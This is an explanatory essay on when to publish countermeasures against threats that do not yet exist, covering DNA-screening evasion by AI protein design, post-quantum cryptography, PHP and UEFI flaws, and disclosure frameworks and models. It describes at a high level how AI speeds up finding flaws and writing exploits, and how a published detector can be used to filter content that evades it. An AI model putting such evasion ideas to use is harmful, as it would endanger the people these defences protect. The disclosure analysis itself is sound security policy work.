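# Publishing Countermeasures Before the Threat They Counter Exists

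## What publishing a defence before the threat means

Defenders often build countermeasures before anyone has mounted the attack they are meant to prevent, detect or limit. Cryptographers have designed ciphers to resist quantum computers that nobody has built yet, and vaccine researchers prepare for viruses that nobody has seen. Once a defence works, its makers have to decide whether and when to publish it, and how much to reveal. Publishing lets other defenders prepare, but it can also show attackers what is possible or how to get round the defence.

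Microsoft faced this choice when it found a flaw in the software that screens DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order use this software to compare each requested sequence with databases of known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that freely available AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite a known toxin so thoroughly that the software would no longer recognise it. No attack had occurred, but he and a colleague, Bruce Wittmann, tested the idea in simulation, and the rewritten sequences passed the filters, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. A better filter was feasible, but asking DNA companies to install it would mean explaining what the old one missed. Jake Beal, who worked on the new filter, asked the others, "Who can we safely tell?" Microsoft reported that the group worked quietly for ten months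 and sent its fix to DNA companies around the world. The group described the problem in the journal *Science* only afterwards, in October 2025.

Knowledge of this sort is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both protection and harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named the general problem in *Information Hazards*. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and false alarms.

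Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from software security. A patch is a change that removes a flaw. An embargo is an agreed period in which only those who must act on a finding know about it. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, though people use the word loosely. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates the handling of software flaws. Its *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists two common definitions of zero-day and a third from United States government policy. Under one of the common definitions, the public learns of the flaw before the product's maker does, which creates an emergency. Under the policy definition, neither knows about it, so the flaw is still secret. CERT/CC avoids the term in its own guide to disclosure, but Microsoft called the screening problem the first biological zero-day.

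### Three senses of "before"

A defence can come before the threat because attackers lack the tool, because the danger itself has not appeared, or because attackers have not noticed an existing weakness. In each case, defenders have a head start, the time before attackers can use the same knowledge or tool. The head start has to be longer than the rollout time, the period from when a defence becomes available until it is in use nearly everywhere it is needed. But defenders can estimate the head start only in some cases.

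A large quantum computer is the standard example of a missing tool. It would break much of the public-key encryption now in use, and cryptographers have already developed post-quantum cryptography, which includes encryption and signatures that run on ordinary computers and should resist quantum ones. Defenders can roughly date this threat by comparing the machines engineers have built with the machine an attack would need, but both can change. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) estimated for Google that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the hardware units of a quantum computer) would break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies. That was about a twentieth of the previous requirement, and the reduction came from better algorithm design.

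Mathematical advances alone can also break a cipher. In an October 2026 post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, the cryptographer Matthew Green estimated a 15% chance that people "functionally lose confidence" in existing public-key encryption. Green argued that because AI produces surprises far faster than people can replace standards, only advance preparation will help.

Researchers can't measure an unknown virus, and because nobody is building it, they have no project to watch. It may emerge next year or in forty years, and the first clear warning may be the first cluster of patients. Researchers can prepare only for whole families of viruses, without knowing which member will emerge. Some dangers that don't exist yet can be given a range of dates, because somebody would have to make them. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, hypothetical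 organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life, which might resist much of the human immune system. Members of the group wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could be possible in 10 to 30 years. Some of the scientists had spent years working towards the technology, so the warning was addressed to researchers who could prevent the danger by not creating the bacteria.

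Defenders who find a software flaw cannot tell whether they are ahead of attackers. The flaw exists from the day the faulty code ships, so an attacker may already have found it. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that AI models at the two companies independently found the same critical flaw in UEFI, the firmware that starts a computer. Since two companies found it separately, a third party with no reason to announce it could have found it too.

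In 2024, an outside audit found a weakness in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports, from the PHP Foundation's account, that nobody then knew how to use the weakness to take control of a server, that all the possible repairs threatened to break other software, and that work on a fix stalled. On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported that weakness and a related one, and had working attacks. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits.

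The foundation released patches on October 21. Amazon had recorded an exploitation attempt four days earlier, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Whittaker judges in *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) that the web largely escaped the mass break-ins people had feared. Still, PHP's maintainers had treated the weakness as unexploitable for two years, and they had no way of knowing when that stopped being true.

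The DNA-screening problem is more like the PHP case than the quantum-computing one. The protein-design tools were public and the flaw was already in the filters, so the group could not know whether anyone else had found it.

### What attackers can gain

Publishing a defence can draw attackers' attention to a target, prove to them that an attack is feasible, give them a method, or show them what the defence misses.

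It is easy to overlook that publishing a defence draws attention to the weakness it addresses. Bostrom pointed out that a person who wants to do harm has countless avenues to search, and that defenders who single out their worst vulnerabilities do part of the searching for him. This holds even when every fact was already public. AI has made such hints more useful to attackers. Willison (2026) relayed a report from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. About ten minutes after developers shared a fix for discussion, a website was receiving probes for the flaw. Madhavapeddy then found that his own AI agents could work out the exploit from a rough idea of the bug. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) similarly concluded that a "mere rumor" of a bug is enough to find an exploit.

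That is only one maintainer's experience, but the PHP Foundation took rumour just as seriously. On October 20, about two days before the planned release, the catalogue numbers of the two flaws began circulating online. No technical details came with them, but the foundation still brought the release forward by a day.

That same evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working against several targets. The video gave away few details, but it proved that the attack was possible. The foundation thought this sped up other people's attempts, though Greig reports that it found no working exploit among those that circulated that evening. Bostrom makes the same point about the nuclear bomb, arguing that merely demonstrating that a bomb is possible makes it more likely that somebody else will succeed in building one.

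When most people think of a dangerous publication, they picture a method, such as a genetic sequence, a blueprint, or in software a proof of concept, which is code that carries out the attack to show that the flaw is real. Papers about defences often include a method because they have to convince readers that the defence is necessary. Sometimes the countermeasure itself reveals the method. Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the PHP patch under embargo, published it early, so any attacker could study the fix to find the flaw while other users were still waiting for the official release.

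The last kind of help is specific to defences, because an attacker can practise against a detector that anyone can run. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the example of Grover, an AI model that researchers at the University of Washington built to generate fake news so that they could learn to detect it. When the team kept only the Grover articles that passed the detection system, those articles were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way.

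### What defenders can gain

On the other side, publication can bring warning, scrutiny, adoption and coordination.

A warning helps most when defenders know of a weakness but give it low priority. PHP's maintainers knew the essential fact in 2024, but the fix became their security team's first priority after reports in August 2026 made the full impact clear. Public scrutiny also improves the defence itself, because outsiders catch mistakes its makers missed. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* explains that many open-source projects handle security problems in public so that more people can review the flaw and test the proposed fix.

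Adoption takes longer. People can't install a cipher they haven't heard of, and Babbush and Neven stress that post-quantum replacements for today's blockchains exist but will take time to put in place. Coordination means getting many parties to act at the same time. PHP's distributors received the patch early so that their users could update as soon as the flaws became public, and Chainguard's lapse undermined this coordination.

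Some of these gains don't require publication. If the defenders are few and easy to identify, someone can warn and coordinate them in private. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, 2025) describes work with four DNA synthesis companies that greatly improved the detection of altered sequences before the wider public knew about the problem. Scrutiny by strangers, or adoption by millions of website owners, is much harder to arrange in secret.

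### AI-enabled threats

Three abilities of AI systems bear on these decisions: finding flaws, writing attacks and designing biological molecules.

Finding software flaws now takes little skill or time. Greg Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours, in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use (*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, 2026). Publicly disclosed flaws for 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, *Bugmageddon?*, 2026). About half of the flaws that AI discovers let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, according to Markovic (*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, 2026). These figures cover only disclosed flaws and leave out attackers' own discoveries until somebody catches an attack, so they are a better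 measure of defenders' workload than of the danger.

AI has also shortened the time it takes to turn a flaw into a working attack. Calif's researchers, working with AI, found a bug in the calling feature of the messaging app WeChat and wrote a first exploit for it in about two days. They needed one more week to build a worm that spreads from phone to phone without anyone answering a call. The ability also spreads quickly from one AI developer to others. Anthropic tested several models on a sample of 100 tasks in attacking compiled programs. Its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, took full control of the program in 6% of trials and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in 4%, while the earlier models in the comparison never did. Willison quotes both results.

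The evidence on biological design is more limited. Horvitz and Wittmann worked by simulation, so they showed that the rewritten sequences could pass the filters, but not whether the resulting proteins would still be poisonous.

### Three positions on disclosure

People in software security have long disagreed about what to do with a newly found flaw, and three positions have emerged. Under no disclosure, the finder and the maker keep everything private. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, including a proof of concept, and gives the maker a day's notice or none. Supporters argue that this lets users protect themselves and puts pressure on makers to produce a fix. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the maker privately, then tells the public after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC considers this the best balance, though nothing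 compels anyone to follow it. Finders "always remain free" to go public, according to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

Augustus Uht, an engineering professor at the University of Rhode Island, argued on the blog of SIGARCH, a society for computer architects, that security flaws should not be disclosed until attackers are already using them. He reasoned that there are practically endless flaws, so revealing one more makes nobody safer, and that companies reasonably assign their limited staff to widely known flaws. His example was Spectre, a weakness in processor design that researchers disclosed in January 2018. About half a year passed before anyone had an effective remedy that did not badly slow the machines.

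Uht conceded that attackers had made little use of Spectre in the meantime. The larger difficulty is that his argument depends on attackers rarely reaching the same knowledge without the publication. But several teams using AI found the same PHP flaws within months, and Otto's six hours suggest that the number of people able to do such work is growing quickly. Concealment can also backfire because, as Bostrom observed, an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is worth having.

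Coordinated disclosure has a different weak point because it depends on someone who can receive the news in confidence and repair the fault. PHP had a foundation to do this. Microsoft's group had to recruit screening companies and software makers one by one before it could coordinate anything, and an unknown virus has no maker to contact. Shevlane and Dafoe gave a related caution to AI researchers, many of whom had adopted the software world's disclosure habits. A software patch is usually quick to write and easy to distribute, but criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone were exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice.

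## Weighing the help to defenders against the help to attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe based their caution on a list of factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote the list for AI research, but it can be applied to a single paper in any field. It covers only deliberate misuse and effects on security, so anyone using it still has to consider the ordinary benefits of open science separately.

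### What attackers gain

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another anyway. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that generates text, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. A state that runs disinformation campaigns could perhaps have rebuilt it too. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one must consider all potential wrongdoers, most of whom have less talent and computing power than a state. They add that many people can rebuild a model from a paper, but very few outside the field could have come up with the ideas in it.

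Researchers often argue that if they don't publish, another group soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe do not count this as a reason to publish, and want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This rule makes sense for a journal or a funder, since otherwise every group could excuse itself by pointing to the others. It is harder to accept for someone who has a finished defence and knows that a rival will describe the same weakness next month without offering a defence.

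To use the work, attackers must also find it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, which may range from almost nothing to a laboratory and years of practice. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against taking comfort from the shortcomings of a single paper. One objection to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was that the model's text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda. Later models, including Grover, began to remove that obstacle by accepting instructions such as a headline.

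Transferability is how much knowledge produced for one side also helps the other. It matters more for countermeasures than for most research, because people who publish countermeasures intend to share only defensive knowledge. A detector's design transfers easily, as the Grover team found, but some knowledge hardly transfers at all. In Shevlane and Dafoe's example, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

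Together, these factors imply that a publication helps some attackers much more than others. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. The zone extends up to very capable attackers if only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, and down to people with almost no skill if the publication contains ready-made attack code. Different parts of one publication can also have different zones. A scientific insight mostly helps strong attackers who nearly discovered it themselves, while code mostly helps weaker ones, because strong attackers could write their own from the paper.

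The zone is a better guide than the usual question of whether "attackers" already know. In the DNA-screening case, an expert in protein design might well have thought of rewriting a toxin to get past the filters. The worry was someone who could run the design tools but had never thought of using them that way.

### What defenders gain

Defenders, like attackers, gain little from an insight they would soon have had themselves. A warning about an obvious danger also helps them little. It helps most when a system has many hidden weaknesses and defenders don't know which one to repair. In some fields, the likely defenders are also the people most likely to make the discovery on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and spends heavily on preventing misuse of its platform.

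If no defence exists yet, the benefit depends on how many people will start work on one. Researchers who publish attacks tend to assume that somebody will. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed papers on AI agents that attack computer systems and found that 57% recognised that the work could be misused, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) offers an explanation. A surprising attack is easy to present and judge, but anyone proposing a defence has to claim that it withstands every attack tried so far, and the next paper may break it. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement, but it suggests that publishing an attack will attract further attacks more readily than defences.

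A good solution also has to be possible, because a warning about a problem that can't be fixed mostly informs attackers. Vaccine researchers have had no success with HIV, and when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, airports had no cheap and effective defense against drones, because a drone can approach a large site from almost any direction.

Finally, defenders have to put a countermeasure in place, and the cost can cancel the benefit. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. He wrote that the only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant replacing locks by hand in offices, hotels and apartment blocks around the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. In computer security, Blaze's field, publishing a flaw usually leads to a repair, but the locksmiths knew that publishing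 a flaw in locks would not get them replaced.

### Whether software's lessons hold for AI

Nearly every factor favors publishing software flaws. They are quick to patch, patching usually removes them completely, and attackers have a fair chance of finding them without help, so keeping them secret achieves less. Nuclear engineering is at the other extreme, because knowledge of it makes bombs easier to build but does almost nothing to protect a city from them.

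Shevlane and Dafoe thought that publishing AI research often helps defenders less, relative to attackers, than the researchers had assumed. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, justified publishing a language model in full by comparing AI with information security and arguing that researchers needed such tools to expose and guard against malicious uses. The makers of Grover argued similarly. But nobody can patch people's trust in a familiar voice the way they patch software, and telling the public to distrust what it reads may also lead people to distrust what is true. Detection helps in part, but a system that caught every synthetic voice might have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and that this fraction was larger than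 in computer security.

This conclusion still fits impersonation and propaganda, but it now fits some other uses of AI less well because the weaknesses they exploit are easier to fix. Many of the AI-enabled threats that now worry defenders are attacks on ordinary software, which can be patched, and the weakness in DNA screening was in filters that a fairly small number of companies could replace.

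AI has weakened the case for disclosure in software itself. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) list three conditions under which coordinated disclosure protects users. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the maker must patch it before attackers rediscover it, and attackers must take longer to turn the finished patch into an attack than users take to install it. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI threatens all three conditions.

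Landolt and colleagues also modelled a contest in which a defender and an attacker both receive the same AI model. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender was hardly better off. The attacker has fewer steps to complete and so reaches a working exploit sooner, and a better AI model doesn't make users install patches faster. The defender did gain when it alone had the newer model. The numbers are tentative because a panel of AI-simulated experts assigned each model's abilities. The argument about slow patching doesn't depend on the panel, and it applies to any publication that speeds up both sides equally.

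### Secrecy against a first attack and a repeated one

Shevlane and Dafoe drew on the legal scholar Peter Swire, who had tried to reconcile the programmers' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the soldiers' slogan "loose lips sink ships". In a 2004 article, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire rated disclosure's help to attackers and its help to defenders as high or low, which gives four cases. Disclosure helps defenders and barely helps attackers in the open-source case, and does the reverse in the military case. It helps both in the case Swire calls information sharing, and it makes little difference to either when the facts are already in the public domain.

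In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Swire explains the difference between soldiers and programmers by imagining a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser falls in, but the second has heard about the pit and walks round it, so the secret protects the house only once. Attackers can easily probe a firewall, a mass-market program or a cipher again and again and tell each other what they learn, so hiding the design of such defences gains little. Defenders can recover some of the advantage by moving the pits between attacks. A trespasser can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there, so Swire thought secrecy more useful for surveillance than for most computer defences.

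Whether to publish a countermeasure depends partly on whether an attacker can test the defence without being caught. An attacker with a copy of the DNA-screening software could try as many altered sequences as he liked, while one who had to place real orders with a company would reveal a little about himself each time. The company could also keep its exact rules secret for longer.

Swire also showed that the open-source case for disclosure can fail, because any of its three assumptions can be false. These are that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, that it leads to better designs, and that it spreads effective defences to others. Secrecy suits an organisation, such as an army, that can identify its own defenders and order them to act, while disclosure suits users whom nobody can reach privately or command.

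### Who makes better use of the information

Swire's model ranks the two effects without measuring them, which is why Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called it "semi-mathematical". In *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (2010), the political scientists Shapiro and Siegel used game theory to analyse when a government should release information that terrorists could also use. They distinguish between information about how terrorists operate, general information that could reveal undiscovered weaknesses, and information about a particular target's known weaknesses.

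With general information, both sides are searching for the same weaknesses, and releasing it speeds up both searches. The government should release it if its side is sufficiently better at finding and fixing weaknesses than terrorists are at finding them. Shapiro and Siegel thought this was usually so, because a whole society of analysts faces a small group in hiding. Their best example is the American border system that checks visitors' fingerprints. Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used performance data from a government website to show that terrorists could get past the system by degrading their prints, and that it could compensate by scanning more fingers when the prints were poor, even if terrorists knew exactly how it worked. The programme moved to adopt a version of this.

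Publishing information about a known weakness makes terrorists more likely to learn of the target, but it usually makes an attack less likely to succeed, because owners and outside experts can improve the protection. Shapiro and Siegel conclude that a government should release the information when terrorists probably know already and the protective gain is large, and keep it secret when neither is true. To judge what attackers know, they suggest asking whether a casual observer or a directed internet search would find the weakness. Anyone can see chemical tankers on a railway near the Capitol, but it would take substantial research to find out whether airport swabs miss a certain explosive.

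Publicity can also force owners to act. American power companies had long kept few spare transformers, even though these are custom-built and take months to replace. The companies began to stockpile them seriously only after many articles had described the danger. But protecting one site can send attackers to another, so a government may prefer to stay silent about a site if publicity would redirect an attack to one it values more.

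Officials could try to avoid the dilemma by sharing information only with selected experts. Shapiro and Siegel think this works better for a known weakness, because the government can simply tell the affected system's owner, than for general information. To share general information selectively, officials have to know who the right experts are and what they need. The managers of the fingerprint system had never considered that someone might degrade his own prints, so they would not have thought of sending their data to Wein and Baveja.

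Shapiro and Siegel's confidence in society's advantage was easier to justify in 2010, when analysis was scarce and a small group in hiding had little of it. Otto's WordPress discovery suggests that attackers can now get competent analysis cheaply. Defenders have the same models and far more people, but their advantage in analysis may be smaller than Shapiro and Siegel assumed.

Fear of blame may push officials towards secrecy whatever the balance of risks. In a survey of 186 homeland security officials, about 53% thought a political backlash "very likely" if they released information about a weakness and somebody then attacked it. Officials seldom face the same blame for an attack that better-informed defenders might have prevented.

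### Who is delayed

Both frameworks take into account whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks the same about defenders and combines the two answers in one calculation. He considers an AI model that its developer could release or restrict, and estimates how long each group would need to get an equivalent by other means, such as theft or a rival's release. The benefit that release adds for a group by a given date is the model's usefulness to that group multiplied by the chance that the group would otherwise still lack an equivalent.

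Suppose attackers would need five years on average to get an equivalent of the model, and defenders eight months. After one year, there would be an 82% chance that attackers still lacked one and a 22% chance that defenders did. If the model is equally useful to both, release would help attackers about 3.7 times as much as defenders. If attackers are faster, withholding the model mostly delays defenders. The Goldilocks zone corresponds to cases like that of unskilled opportunists, who have almost no other way to get an equivalent and so gain nearly the full benefit from release.

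In Commey's analysis, widespread petty misuse or irreversible harm can outweigh the gain from releasing a model, however fast attackers are. His simulation results also depend heavily on the assumptions. When he widened the range of values he considered plausible, the share of cases in which permanent restriction came out best rose from 7.7% to 32.3%. Developers can use such simulations to find which estimates would change their decision, but they need other evidence to make those estimates.

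### An illustrative model of rollout

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers makes the comparison clearer. A defence exists and takes d months to roll out everywhere at a steady pace. If its makers publish now, rollout begins now, and attackers can use the publication after t months. If they don't publish, they hold the defence ready and begin rollout only when an attack comes. The chance of an attack is q with publication and p without it. Harm is proportional to the share of systems still exposed, added up over the months of attack.

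With publication, the share still exposed when attacks begin is (d − t)/d. It then falls steadily to zero over the remaining d − t months. On a graph this is a triangle, and its area is (d − t)²/2d. Expected harm is therefore q(d − t)²/2d. Without publication, everyone is exposed when the attack begins and the share takes all d months to reach zero, so expected harm is p × d/2. Publishing does less harm if

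q/p < (d/(d − t))².

The right-hand side is the largest factor by which publication can multiply the chance of an attack and still be worthwhile. The results for a 12-month rollout follow.

| Head start (t) | Share exposed when attacks begin | Harm if attacked, in months of full exposure | Publishing wins if q/p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 100% | 6 | 1 |
| 3 months | 75% | 3.38 | 1.78 |
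| 6 months | 50% | 1.5 | 4 |
| 9 months | 25% | 0.38 | 16 |
| 12 months or more | 0% | 0 | always |

With a head start of three months, publishing is still the better choice if it raises the chance of attack by less than 78%. If that chance would otherwise be 20%, it has to stay below about 36%. With nine months, the limit is a factor of 16. Because no probability can exceed 100%, publishing is then better whenever the chance of attack without it is above one in sixteen, and the defenders don't need to estimate q, the chance of attack with publication.

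Tripling the head start from three months to nine raises the limit ninefold, because a later attack both finds fewer exposed systems and has less time to harm them. The limit depends only on the ratio of t to d, so halving the rollout time raises it as much as doubling the head start. Mosca's inequality, which cryptographers use to decide when to begin replacing a cipher, likewise compares how long a change takes with how long the threat will take to arrive. If replacing Blaze's locks took twenty years and burglars needed three months to learn his method, the limit would be 1.03, so publication would have to leave the chance of burglary almost unchanged.

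Landolt and colleagues use the same steady rollout for software patches. They assume that every system has the patch after nine weeks, because the industry's average time to fix a flaw is 63 days. But in a steady rollout the average user installs the patch halfway through, so an average of 63 days implies that reaching everyone takes about 18 weeks. They also report that attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit within hours. With so short a head start, the limit is close to 1, and publishing can at best break even unless attackers were coming anyway. This agrees with an earlier model they cite, by Canann, in which disclosure helps only if enough users still install the patch and attackers can find unknown flaws so easily that they would attack regardless.

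The calculation understates the harm from waiting because it assumes that defenders notice an attack at once. When Swire circulated his 2004 article on a security mailing list, Dave Aitel of the security firm Immunity objected that computer and physical security are very different. Anyone would notice a stolen chair, but, he asked, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" If an attack goes unnoticed for three months, every system stays exposed for those months before rollout begins, and the harm from waiting rises from 6 months of full exposure to 9. The limit on q/p then rises from 1.78 to 2.67 with a three-month head start, and from 1 to 1.5 with none.

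### Rolling out quietly first

Defenders can also begin rollout in secret and publish later, as Microsoft's group did with its filter. If they roll out secretly for s months at the same pace and then publish, attackers can use the publication s + t months after rollout began. The secret period adds s months to the head start, so the limit becomes (d/(d − s − t))². With a 12-month rollout (d = 12) and a three-month head start (t = 3), three secret months raise the limit from 1.78 to 4, and six raise it to 16.

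The risk of a secret rollout is that somebody may find the flaw before publication. In the plan with six quiet months, attackers who have to wait for publication cause 0.38 months of full exposure. If they find the flaw on their own after two months, they cause 4.17. Measured rates of independent discovery give some idea of how likely such an early find is. A secret rollout may also be slower, since its organisers can approach only people they know and trust. At half the normal pace, six quiet months would achieve only as much as three at full pace.

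Commey derives the chance that a private period achieves its purpose. Let μ be the rate at which the chosen defenders complete their work, λ the rate at which attackers get an equivalent without the publication, and τ the length of the period. The chance that defenders finish before attackers succeed and before the period ends is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a private period of one year succeeds with a probability of about 11%. Extending it indefinitely raises this only to 11.1%. When attackers are that much faster, a longer private period is almost useless, and the effort is better spent on speeding up the defenders.

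### What the calculation leaves out

Some systems can never be updated, and even a few of them change the result greatly. Suppose 5% of systems never receive the defence and attackers, once they begin, continue for ten years. With a nine-month head start, the limit on q/p falls from 16 to about 1.8. Even a head start longer than the whole rollout no longer guarantees that publishing is the better choice, because the limit is then just under 2. Before relying on a long head start, defenders should find out which systems will never receive the defence and whether anyone can disconnect or replace them.

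Publication may also affect the pace of rollout. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets a deadline for disclosing a flaw and a software maker that decides when to release the patch. Left alone, the maker usually releases the patch later than is best for society, so the public body should shorten the deadline to speed up the release. A threat to publish can therefore reduce d, which the simple calculation treats as fixed.

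Attackers also adapt. The calculation counts a system as safe once it has the defence, but if attackers learn to evade a published detector, the share of exposed systems rises again. They may also switch to a different target, as Shapiro and Siegel pointed out.

The calculation also counts a hospital and a hobbyist's website equally, although an attack on the hospital is far worse. Harm falls faster than the share of exposed systems if hospitals update first, and more slowly if they update last. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, in *Network Security*, point out that disclosure protects only the customers who install the update, but also helps attackers work out the flaw. Total harm can therefore fall while customers who don't update are worse off than if the maker had not disclosed the flaw.

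The calculation, a ratio of two probabilities, also leaves out every benefit of openness other than security. Shevlane and Dafoe mention scientific progress, economic growth and public oversight of research. These benefits could justify a publication that slightly increases the expected harm from attacks.

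## Finding out what attackers would learn

Whether a publication makes an attack more likely depends on what attackers would have known by the same date without it. A publisher can't look that up, but can narrow it down by breaking the work into separate claims. A paper on a new defence usually reveals that a weakness exists, roughly where it lies, how to exploit it and how the defence responds. Attackers may already know some of this, as in the DNA-screening case, where only the filters' failure was new.

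For each claim, the publisher has to judge how many other people are already investigating the same thing, and whether a competent reader could work the claim out from the rest of the publication. Withholding something that readers can derive does little good. For example, outsiders quickly reconstructed the quantum circuits that Google withheld. The number of people investigating is harder to judge from inside a project. The best evidence on this comes from software security, where software makers often record when a second person reports a known flaw.

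### How often two people find the same flaw

Two teams published estimates in 2017, during a US debate over whether intelligence agencies should keep flaws for spying or report them to the makers. If other people rarely find the same flaw, an agency that keeps one adds little to the public's risk.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied 207 flaws spanning 14 years from the private collection of a group that develops exploits. They estimated that outsiders discover and publicise about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. CyberScoop reported that the figure was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years, and that a flaw lasted 6.9 years on average before it became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* concluded that prompt disclosure brings relatively little benefit if outsiders find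 the flaws in governments' own collections at similar rates.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates using the makers' records. It counted how many serious flaws in four widely used products had been reported by at least two separate parties.

| Product | Period | Serious flaws | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
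| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Most second reports came early. Within three months of the first report, somebody else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones, which are 11 and 23 times RAND's 90-day figure. After a year, the gap narrowed to about twofold for Chrome and fourfold for Android.

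The studies' results differ partly because they covered different flaws. RAND's suppliers wanted flaws they could use to break into systems, and about 60% of the collection concerned closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and his colleagues studied open-source products that many people search for flaws, often for a reward. The studies also counted second discoveries differently. Ablon and Bogart could see a second discovery only when it became public, so if two groups held the same flaw in secret, the figures would not include them. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted any two parties, including Google's own automated testing system, that reported the same flaw to the maker.

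Once a fix is out, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the makers' records cover only the weeks or months before the fix. A slow maker therefore receives more duplicate reports than a fast one, even if outsiders search equally hard for flaws in both makers' products.

Both datasets are imperfect. RAND had accurate dates for only 61% of its flaws, and outsiders couldn't inspect the collection. Herr and colleagues' first version counted some reports that Google's testing system generated twice, and correcting this lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. Their OpenSSL figure is surely too low, because OpenSSL's records credit only one of the two teams that found Heartbleed, the library's most famous flaw, within days of each other in 2014.

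Averaging the two results would be a mistake because they apply to different kinds of flaws. The higher rates are roughly right for a serious flaw in a popular browser, while RAND's figure suits an obscure flaw that took unusual skill to find. Both results also measure rediscovery by anyone, whereas the publisher needs the rate for attackers, who don't report what they find.

Even rough rates can settle some decisions. In the earlier example of a twelve-month rollout with a three-month head start, suppose attackers will strike whatever the defenders do. Six months of secret rollout before publication then does less harm on average than publishing at once if the chance that attackers find the flaw themselves after two months is below about 79%. If secrecy halves the pace of the rollout until the defenders publish or the attackers appear, the limit falls to about 53%.

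According to the 2017 figures, the chance that someone else finds the flaw within six months is about 3% for RAND's collection and 22% for Android. That risk is easily low enough to justify secrecy while a rollout is making progress, but not when the maker repairs nothing, because the delay then provides no protection.

### Duplicate reports in 2026

In late April 2026, the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported that a company's website accepted forged payment confirmations, which let a customer take a $5,000 item for free. He was the eleventh person to report the flaw in about six weeks, the first report having come in March. Coordinated disclosure commonly gives a vendor 90 days to produce a fix. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* lists assumptions behind that period that Anand thinks no longer hold, including that the person who finds a flaw is probably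 the only one who has and that anyone else will take time to find it. He also asked how many people had found the flaw and told nobody.

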